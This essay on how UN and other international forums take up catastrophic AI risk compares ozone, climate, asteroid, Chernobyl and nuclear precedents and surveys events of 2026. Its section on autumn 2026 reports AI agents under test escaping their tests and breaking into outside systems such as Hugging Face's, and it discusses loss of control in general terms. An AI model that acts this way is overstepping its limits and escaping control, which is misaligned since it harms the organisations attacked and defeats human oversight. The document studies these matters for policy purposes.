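UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wanted to repeat his success with ozone and wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to ask for action on climate change. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes the argument that followed in Washington. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency supported a convention. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report had not been written by government officials, and the White House thought the evidence inconclusive and action expensive. They compromised on an intergovernmental panel to assess the science, which became the IPCC. The panel gave the administration time but also made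 a convention more feasible by involving other governments.

The General Assembly took up climate change as a separate subject because Malta asked it to. Malta's letter of 9 September 1988, *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1988), used the Assembly's procedure for important and urgent matters. Climate Home News reports that a warning from the law professor David Attard inspired the initiative, and that Malta wanted to show that a small country could influence international affairs. A dozen other countries spoke, all in support. Colombia's delegate predicted that action would be difficult because of the power of oil and car companies in rich countries and debt and poverty in developing ones.

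Malta had to give up its preferred wording. The title of Malta's first draft, *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988), used a legal term that governments had applied to the deep seabed and that suggests shared ownership. The resolution that governments adopted without a vote on 6 December, the UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), called climate change a "common concern" instead. Some American officials had accepted the IPCC as a way to put off a treaty, but three months after Malta's letter the resolution asked for recommendations, through the panel, on "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate".

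A heat wave in the United States in June 1988 drew so many journalists to a climate conference in Toronto that the organisers had to add press rooms. The heat wave can't explain the creation of the IPCC, because the World Meteorological Organization had called for an intergovernmental mechanism to assess climate change a year earlier. But it may well have made governments more receptive to Malta's proposal that the UN General Assembly take up climate change.

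Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, and in 1997 the Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions. Bodansky (2011), in *Prologue to the Climate Change Convention*, finds it striking how quickly the issue developed. LibreTexts' *A Brief History of Climate Diplomacy*, however, argues that diplomats became good at writing agreements that had little effect on emissions. The two judgments are compatible, since Bodansky's is mainly about reaching agreements and LibreTexts' is mainly about their effects.

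### Asteroid impacts

In 1980 a group of scientists proposed that an asteroid impact had wiped out the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. At a UN space conference in Vienna in 1999, governments called for better international coordination of work on near-Earth objects. The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space set up a team in 2001 to work out how. The team eventually proposed a network to share observations and warnings, and a group of space agencies to plan how to deflect an asteroid.

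In February 2013, while a subcommittee was meeting in Vienna to consider these recommendations, a meteor about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia. It injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. The General Assembly welcomed the recommendations that December, and the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group started work in 2014.

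This case is mixed because the groups were designed before the meteor but approved after it. Governments might well have approved them anyway, because they cost very little and don't require anyone to build a telescope or launch a spacecraft. Individual countries still do the expensive work. In 2022, for example, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

### What differed, and what AI shares

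| | Ozone | Climate | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | UNEP under Tolba; later also the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries | Tolba and a group of scientists, then Malta | Scientists and the UN space committee |
| Early evidence | Chemistry and models; a measured hole from 1985 | Atmospheric measurements and models | Craters, fossils and the 1994 collision with Jupiter |
| First cheap commitment | A research plan, 1977 | The IPCC, 1988 | Warning and planning groups, 2014 |
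| Main opponents | CFC producers and some European governments | Fossil fuel companies, oil exporters and the White House | None of any importance |
| Years from warning to discussion | 2 (1974–1976) | 3 (1985–1988) | 19 (1980–1999) |
| Years from discussion to a binding limit or duty | 11 (1976–1987) | 9 (1988–1997) | None after 27 years |

These intervals depend on the choice of starting date. If the count starts in 1896, when Svante Arrhenius described the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide, the General Assembly took 92 years to debate climate change. The Security Council's 2023 meeting on AI came 58 years after the mathematician I. J. Good raised the problem of controlling an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, but less than two months after the 2023 statement on extinction. Governments have now discussed catastrophic AI risk for about three years without accepting a limit. That is not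 slow compared with ozone or climate, though they may have less time to act on AI.

Governments did something about all three dangers, so these cases also can't show which feature mattered most. A fair test would include dangers that never reached the agenda. Still, the costs differed greatly. A serious response to climate change would have meant rebuilding the energy industry at the heart of most economies. Agrawala thinks that in 1985, when governments adopted the Vienna Convention on ozone, climate science was probably at least as strong as ozone science. But only ozone had a coalition of influential governments that wanted a treaty.

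Like ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI models have few producers. Almost every country burns coal, oil or gas, but a limit on frontier models would initially affect a handful of companies, most of them in two countries. As with climate change, however, restraint would be expensive, because governments expect AI to raise productivity across the economy. Refrigerators still keep food cold with a different gas, but nobody can yet offer a substitute for the best AI models that has all their abilities and is guaranteed to stay under control. If researchers found a way to build one, limiting AI would become much more like limiting ozone-depleting chemicals.

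Of the earlier dangers, asteroids differ most from AI. Companies don't profit from an asteroid impact and militaries don't want one, but both may want more powerful AI systems. Military rivalry also makes AI harder to address than ozone depletion or climate change.

Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead and improve the estimate with each observation, and chemists could check their predictions against the amount of ozone in the air. Researchers have no comparable measurement for the chance of losing control of AI. The lack of one does not justify waiting for proof, since governments started negotiating on ozone while the estimates were still fluctuating.

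In both the ozone and climate cases, governments also tied an easy commitment to a next step. The Vienna Convention led directly to talks on a protocol, and in the 1988 resolution governments requested elements of a convention. The nearest AI equivalent is the "common understandings" to be sought at the UN's second Dialogue, which are much weaker because they need not lead to a limit or a treaty.

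### Would an IPCC for AI create political will?

People often propose an "IPCC for AI" as a first step towards international action. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that a shared scientific understanding has been necessary for progress on problems such as climate change, though it doesn't guarantee cooperation. They wanted governments to help write a broad UN report, much as they do at the IPCC, and independent scientists to publish a separate report on advanced AI every year.

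They advised against a purely scientist-led panel at the UN, because it might dilute the material on AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The UN chose a panel fairly close to the kind they advised against. Its members are individual experts, whereas the IPCC's members are governments, which approve its summaries line by line.

The best evidence that such a panel can create political will comes from Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the climate negotiations until 1993. He told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have concluded the convention without the IPCC. He thought taking part in the panel had taught many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. The number of non-OECD countries at the IPCC's full sessions rose from 14 in 1988 to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995. Skodvin suggests in *Origin and Design*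 that government membership may also have helped keep climate on the political agenda.

Ripert had chaired an IPCC committee, so he was not a neutral witness. Countries could also attend out of interest without being willing to cut emissions, and some may have come because negotiations had started. A stronger objection is that the General Assembly asked for elements of a convention in December 1988, a month after the IPCC first met and well before it published a report. Scientists had helped to bring that about, but through Villach, the press and personal contacts rather than an IPCC report. They also did not control what politicians did with their findings. Before the Toronto conference, a group of scientists and policy experts had calculated that keeping warming to a rate that ecosystems could tolerate might require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66%, but the conference called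 for a 20% cut.

Agrawala concluded that the IPCC's reports had occasional but significant influence, mostly by triggering and sustaining concern and much less by shaping what governments did next. A scientific panel can probably create some political will where officials don't know or don't trust the science. It is much less useful where they understand the danger and still expect to gain from taking the risk, as some officials in Washington and Beijing may.

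The early IPCC finished its first report in 21 months, far faster than it works now, and it also did more than assess science. One of its three working groups studied possible responses and legal measures, which Ripert thought saved the treaty negotiators from starting from scratch. An American official chaired that group, and according to Skodvin the United States reportedly used the position to argue that there was no urgency. Brazil and Mexico distrusted the IPCC and pressed the General Assembly to take charge of the negotiations. The UN therefore separated climate science from policy when it had a negotiation that could take over the policy work, whereas it separated the two from the start for AI, even though the Dialogue does not negotiate.

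Copying today's IPCC would therefore add slow approval procedures without the early IPCC's work on a treaty. It might be better to involve more officials in the AI panel's work, for instance by asking governments to review drafts and respond in writing, while the scientists keep control of the text. If governments insisted on approving a summary, they could adopt Agrawala's suggestion for the IPCC and require a large majority instead of consensus, so that one or two countries could not hold up the rest. But a summary approved over American or Chinese objections would be unlikely to persuade the government that objected.

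## Does a crisis move the forums?

Governments began work on ozone and climate change before either had killed large numbers of people. Writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, in March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues doubted that AI would follow the same path and argued that governments may coordinate quickly on it only after a crisis has made inaction untenable. AI agents broke out of a company's tests that summer, so what governments did in the autumn gives some idea of whether they were right.

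### Why a crisis might help

Wilkinson and colleagues blame the failure of international talks on AI on governments' conflicting interests rather than a lack of foresight, and think a better-designed summit would not change those interests. A crisis could, because leaders who had put the subject off would have to answer for the damage, and governments that usually block agreements would find it harder to justify doing so. The opportunity for agreement would be short, since attention would move on and governments would return to their old interests.

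They don't want a crisis, and they don't expect one to produce good rules by itself. They want governments to draft agreements and build up technical bodies beforehand, so that something sensible is ready. They think four conditions determine how much a crisis changes:

- framing: people see the event as a danger to everyone rather than one supplier's mistake
- legitimate authority: somebody can decide quickly, and others accept the decision
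- existing institutions: a forum, a mandate or an emergency procedure is already there to use
- aligned incentives: the governments and companies that matter gain enough from the reform to keep it

Suppose AI agents froze card payments in ten countries for a week. Finance ministers could treat this as a software fault at one company or as the first case of a shared danger. If they treated it as a shared danger, the Financial Stability Board could bring them together, because it already exists and central banks trust it. But they would agree on a rule only if each minister thought it would protect their country's banks more than it hurt its AI companies.

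The list has the same weakness as Kingdon's three streams, because it is easy to find a missing condition after a response has failed.

### Chernobyl and the financial crisis

The Soviet government told no other country about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could reach them, and the other deals with help in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the agreement partly to the disaster, which drew attention to a threat that crossed borders, and partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before, which gave the negotiators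 something to work from.

The incentives were also unusually favourable, because neither convention restricted anyone's reactors. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had agreed on a duty to report accidents, but they took eight years, until 1994, to adopt a convention on reactor safety. That convention relies on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on inspectors. If an AI crisis worked the same way, governments could quickly agree to report incidents and still leave frontier models without limits.

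The financial crisis of 2007–08 fits the four conditions better. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, and finance ministries understood how one bank's failure spreads to others. Central banks already had emergency powers. G20 leaders held their first summit two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the following year they replaced a weaker body with the Financial Stability Board. Regulators agreed on stricter capital requirements for banks and began scoring the largest ones on how much damage their failure would do. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically gets closer supervision and must hold more capital. The ministers in Seoul had something similar in mind when they promised shared thresholds for AI models.

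Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries hit by the crisis had little say in these reforms, because bodies dominated by rich countries wrote most of the rules. Governments outside such bodies could have just as little say in the rules written after an AI crisis.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to move the forums if it damages all the major powers equally. An AI crisis may not do that. If a failure shut down hospitals mainly in the United States, the Chinese government might express sympathy but also see an advantage. The two governments might also disagree about the cause, since nobody understands how an AI agent goes wrong as well as central bankers understand a bank run.

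The other two cases that Wilkinson and colleagues discuss give less support to the idea that crises lead to international rules. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the British health service £92 million. The United Kingdom reorganised its own response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping to clarify that hospitals are off limits, although a UN group of experts had already developed the norms they cite by 2015.

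During the COVID-19 pandemic, each country largely went its own way, even though the World Health Organization had a clear mandate to coordinate the response and officially more than seven million people died. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the WHO had declared an emergency.

### Atomic weapons in 1945 and 1946

Atomic weapons reached the UN's agenda within six months of their first use in war. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the General Assembly's first resolution, adopted on 24 January 1946, created a commission to propose how to eliminate such weapons. In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment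 for breaking the rules.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them describes the years after the war as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. That is the kind of opening Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind. But support for the plan eroded, and that work attributes this to the start of the Cold War, excessive secrecy, domestic politics in the countries concerned and worries about sovereignty.

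According to another work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. Moscow had reason to think so, since it would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The commission endorsed the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

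Three of the four conditions were at least partly present in 1946. Everyone saw the danger as shared, the commission had a unanimous mandate from the Assembly, and the UN, though only months old, offered a place to negotiate. But the two main powers had opposing incentives. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, when, according to the same work in Hatz's review, the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The Baruch Plan's failure shows that shock and urgency are not always enough, though one case cannot show that incentives always matter most. If Washington responded to an AI disaster by proposing that every country freeze its models at their current level, Beijing would probably see the proposal much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

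### A crisis that leaves no time to respond

Waiting for a crisis helps only if the crisis is bad enough to change leaders' minds but also mild enough for them to recover from it. The Soviet Union could seal the reactor at Chernobyl and governments could rescue the banks, but they would have no way to reverse a permanent loss of control over AI.

Suppose that each serious AI disaster has a 10% chance of being irreversible, and that governments act only after recovering from three. The chance that the first three are all recoverable is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of an irreversible disaster before governments act. If they acted after the first one instead, that chance would fall to 10%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the value of the preparations that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, because a government with a draft agreement ready may act after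 fewer disasters. Only action before the first disaster would reduce the remaining 10%.

Governments would lose much less by waiting if near misses were enough to make them act. The events of 2026, which were alarming but did not cause a catastrophe, are a rough test of whether near misses are enough.

### The autumn of 2026

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems in May, June and July, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during tests. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for slower development and stricter safety measures, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

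The General Assembly's high-level week, the annual speeches by national leaders, began soon afterwards. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements, up from five delegations four years earlier. In the days before the session, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He called for curbs on AI in his last address to the Assembly, according to CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). The speeches do not produce a negotiated text.

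These counts are weak evidence about the effect of the incidents. The comparison starts in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so most of the increase may have come well before the summer of 2026. The counts also include every speaker who mentioned AI, whether they praised its use in farming or feared losing control of it.

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and convened a meeting on the 23rd, which its foreign minister chaired. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bengio telling ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no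 choice about how fast to go.

The other speakers were Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the speakers' proposals, which overlapped more than one might expect. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Altman wanted fast and accurate reporting, with secure channels to warn governments and infrastructure operators. Amodei wanted countries to notify each other of incidents that matter for global security, and to start with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. He also warned against frightening people with science-fiction imagery.

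The American and Chinese delegates kept to their governments' usual positions on global rules. Neither Xinhua nor Stanciuc mentions a resolution or statement by the Council.

### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, in Paris and by video, on 9 November. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they included Treasury Secretary Bessent, executives of seven companies, and the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that others can still sign.

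The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering malicious use and loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive results in a public repository. They also agreed to strengthen warnings about serious incidents and to study a new mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to set up ways of interrupting the models. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and said they planned secure channels for whistleblowers.

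Macron wrote that he had "secured commitments from everyone", in the translation in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed at first, according to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*. Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and the United States took part but were not on that list. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

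The French presidency described the Call as the first declaration to combine company commitments in support of a coordinated international response. The companies that signed in Seoul in 2024 might dispute that. They had promised to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, and ABC Color's account of the Call includes no equivalent. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. That requirement would give the Call real force, but each country would have to legislate for it.

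### Bridgetown and the second Council debate

Barbados and the UN co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, had said beforehand that no negotiated outcome was planned. The organisers left out military AI, as the UN had done with its scientific panel.

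At the close of the summit, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants wanted support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and they proposed that neighbouring countries share computing power. Although the summit was about safety, the Call was largely about access, which most governments had asked for before the Geneva Dialogue.

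Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the closing text a political appeal without firm funding and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a capacity-building fund, but the text names no donors.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, gave a small country's reasons for wanting rules. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she agreed an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted the right to switch a model off to be a condition of buying it. That condition would give Barbados some protection from a system it had bought, but none from an agent that attacked from abroad.

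The Security Council held an open debate the next day, under Latvia's presidency, on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Guterres repeated his call for a framework and asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems. He spent more of his speech on targeting in war, nuclear command, false information and competition for minerals, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Xinhua article mentions no text adopted by the Council.

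| Event in 2026 | Convened by | Text adopted | Stage reached on catastrophic risk and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level week, September | The General Assembly, as every year | None from the speeches | Mentioned |
| Security Council, 23 September | France | None reported | Scheduled |
| Paris meeting, 9 November | France | Paris Call for AI Security | Partly a commitment, by those who signed |
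| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Barbados and the UN | Bridgetown Call to Action | Scheduled |
| Security Council, 24 November | The Council, under Latvia's presidency | None reported | Mentioned |

### More attention, few obligations

The Security Council moved furthest among the standing forums. The United Kingdom convened its first formal meeting on AI in 2023 and the United States its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea's president chaired a debate in September 2025, and Bengio was due to brief it too, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Speakers at those meetings could mention the danger among many other subjects. In September 2026 the Council set aside a session for the danger for the first time, which is the second of the four stages, but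 it scheduled no follow-up that would take the subject further.

The Paris Call is harder to classify. Governments that sign it make some promises that others could check, such as publishing evaluation results. Before 2026, only companies had made specific promises about severe risks from frontier models. But the Call sets no deadlines and does not limit anyone's models. It also came from a one-off gathering whose participants the host chose, which is not a multilateral forum in the usual sense. It places no obligations on countries that did not sign, and no body exists to ask signatories what they have done.

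Norway and Finland had also issued a call for control of frontier models. By the Bridgetown summit, the European Commission and 32 states, about a sixth of the UN's members, had signed it. The signatures could help a sponsor in the General Assembly identify governments that might support an agenda item, though signing an appeal is much easier than accepting a duty.

After Chernobyl, governments took five months to adopt a binding duty to report accidents. By 4 December, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, no multilateral forum had opened negotiations on a duty to report AI incidents. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chernobyl spread radiation across Europe and Hugging Face recovered. Still, the weak response in 2026 suggests that near misses lead governments to talk sooner than they lead them to accept binding duties. It doesn't refute Wilkinson and colleagues,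 who were writing about large crises.

### Incidents, warnings or sponsors?

The incidents are the most obvious explanation for the new attention, and the subjects under discussion support it. All four speakers at the Council in September wanted better information about incidents. In July, the UN's scientific panel did not include loss of control among its example topics for future briefs, but by the opening of the Assembly it had published a brief on misaligned agents that described the attack on Hugging Face. The UN's own advisers had already suggested sharing incident reports in 2024, so in Kingdon's terms the incidents connected an existing proposal to a problem that everyone could recognise.

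Warnings from company heads probably also helped. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reports that Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that when the people developing the technology say the risks could be profound, the world has a responsibility to take them seriously. But executives had been signing warnings about extinction since 2023 without this result. In September, some of them asked for the first time to slow down, after their own systems had escaped from tests. The incidents may therefore account for part of the executives' influence.

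Governments met in Geneva five days after the scientific panel's report came out, before the July attack, and the co-chairs reported no convergence on loss of control. The report alone evidently had not changed governments' positions by then, but foreign ministries don't revise positions that quickly, and the report may well have influenced what governments said in September. Guterres cited it in Bridgetown alongside the companies' warnings.

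None of these explains why the meetings took place when and where they did. To explain that, one has to look at the sponsors. dpa's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026) reported that Macron was already calling for stronger international regulation at the G7 summit in June. His office presented the November meeting as a continuation of the talks held there. France also happened to hold the Council's presidency in September. The French government might have held both meetings without the July attack, though with a less persuasive subject. Barbados played a part similar to Malta's in 1988, as a small country with no industry to protect and a reason to want rules for others.

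However, sponsors had tried before. In 2023 Guterres asked for a UN body to govern AI. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, asked governments to prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI and named loss of control among the risks. Neither appeal led to negotiations. Most plausibly, the sponsors arranged the meetings and the incidents largely determined what people discussed at them.

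The order of events cannot prove that the incidents moved the forums. The nearest comparison is the autumn of 2025, when the Council also debated AI but had no incidents comparable to those of 2026, when agents went outside their tests. Over the following year, however, the models also changed, the panel published its first report, the companies made their appeals, and Washington and Beijing began talks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the incidents. The order of events also can't show how governments would respond to a disaster that killed people, because they responded differently in 1986 and 1946.

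The attention to AI may not last, since it depends partly on people who will soon leave office. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and he can only recommend that his successor keep AI a priority. But the United Kingdom, which attended the Paris meeting, plans to put AI near the top of the G20's agenda when it takes over the presidency in 2027.

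## Which descriptions of the risk could win governments' support?

The same incident can support very different policies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one official could see a reason to build better cyber defences than China, and another a reason to protect every country from American laboratories. A sponsor who wants negotiations on loss of control therefore has to choose how to describe the risk as well as which forum to raise it in.

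### Five descriptions

Officials and campaigners mostly describe the risk in five ways, often using several in one speech. The table's entries on who would object are partly inference, since governments rarely admit that wording put them off.

| AI risk as | Governments it suits | Governments likely to object | Measures it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race to be won | The United States and some of its supply-chain partners | China, and countries outside the clubs | Export controls or export drives, data centres, fewer rules |
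| A danger shared by all states | Small states, many European governments and, in its statements, China | Any that expect to gain by staying ahead | Incident reporting, shared risk estimates, direct talks |
| A security threat | Countries with strong security agencies | Countries that fear losing access to models | A ban on AI-designed biological weapons, cyber defence, guarded laboratories |
| A question of human control and sovereignty | European and small states, and China | The United States, if it implies an international regulator | Tests before release, ways to interrupt a model |
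| A condition of useful development | Most of the General Assembly | Few, though campaigners may find it weak | Training, testing centres, product standards |

President Trump made the case for an AI race by saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Describing AI as a race doesn't settle which policy to follow. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Biden used the description to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while Trump's adviser David Sacks used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Neither argument gives a government a reason to slow AI development.

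Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted Washington and Beijing to talk about "the shared dangers these technologies pose to each nation". In The Boston Globe's *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (2026), he proposed that they start alone and later bring in the G20 or the whole UN. Describing the dangers as shared gives rivals a selfish reason to cooperate, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But each government has to believe that its own models are dangerous, because an official who thinks only the other side's models are dangerous will want to stay ahead.

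The security description naturally appeals to ministries that already have staff and money for fighting terrorism. Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project think tank, warns in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* that terrorists and organised criminals could use AGI to "conduct attacks at a large scale". The US and Chinese governments can agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons. But this description leads governments to guard models against theft, and the operators of a well-guarded model may still be unable to control it.

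Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, based the appeal they launched in September on human control. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," they wrote, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Xi used similar words at the White House that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). But people disagree about who should be in control. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", which concerns how companies and governments share control rather than how people and machines do. Sovereignty is even more ambiguous. Barbados can invoke it to demand power over foreign companies, the United States to refuse a global regulator, and China to keep out inspectors. Appealing to sovereignty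 can therefore win support for rules while making compliance harder to check.

Almost nobody objects to presenting safety as part of development. China's 2025 action plan called on countries to "unleash the potential of AI while ensuring its safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", as quoted in The Wire China. This approach works well for ordinary products, because a hospital won't buy a diagnostic model it can't trust, but less well for loss of control, because a model could be useful for years before anyone lost control of it. Governments can also accept help with development and neglect safety, and the Bridgetown text was already mostly about access.

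The New Delhi declaration, which was about development, drew far more signatories than the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophe. The difference doesn't show which description is best, because the hosts invited different countries and neither declaration required much of its signatories.

Human control seems the most promising description of the risk for a sponsor who wants limits on frontier models. It identifies the danger, China already uses it, and according to Bessent, Trump has accepted the idea of human control over major military decisions. Developing countries would have more reason to support a proposal framed this way if it also offered them help. No description is likely to remove the American objection to an international regulator, because that objection is about who enforces the rules.

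### The dispute over race rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had suggested moving extreme risks out of the broad AI summits, argued in his 2025 chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that people linked to the United States had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the idea that China is racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance.

He and the researcher Kristy Loke gave their evidence in The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a state project like the Manhattan Project. The government mainly wanted companies to adopt AI to grow the economy. The two argued that the actual race to AGI was between American companies, which used China as an argument against regulation.

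Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that if American officials act as though China is racing, Chinese officials may decide that they have to race. American rhetoric about a race may already be weakening people in China who want restraint. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the first line of the new American AI plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", had made life very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails.

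Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of Chinese policy. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. An article in Transformer also supports his account, but it draws on a paper he co-wrote, so it is not independent evidence. But China's new five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

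The strongest reply is that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the race story but accepts that the competition and its risks are real, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call some rivalry inevitable for now. Chinese officials would notice restrictions on chips even if Americans didn't talk about a race, and American officials can't be sure that a government with little interest in AGI today will feel the same next year.

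As this reply shows, better words would not end the rivalry, but they could still affect how governments compete. "Race" suggests a finish line and a prize for crossing it first. A commentary in Lawfare objects that military AI development has no fixed endpoint, and that racing ahead often speeds up rivals because they quickly copy what the leader knows. The imagined size of the prize also affects whether governments race. In the invented example of two governments deciding whether to race, a country that raced alone gained 10, so racing against a country that held back was worthwhile when the added risk of disaster was below 4%. If officials thought the lead would be short and worth only 7, that threshold would fall to 1%. They would still race at an added risk of up to 7% if they expected the other side to race, so changing the description would not replace inspection.

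Some people think a race could make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give the country time to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would not attack before the United States won the race, and that Washington would then treat safety as an important goal. They think a race brings three dangers: the rival may win, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI they build.

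But race rhetoric hasn't prevented all cooperation. Earlier in 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard, yet in September he proposed the incident channel to China.

### Evidence from surveys

No published study seems to have given officials different descriptions of the same AI risk and then asked whether they support an international agreement. Recent surveys of the public only come close. Hoes and Gilardi varied the descriptions in 2024 and found that headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried, but they did not measure support for an agreement.

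Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about policies instead. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. After reading a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating it. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

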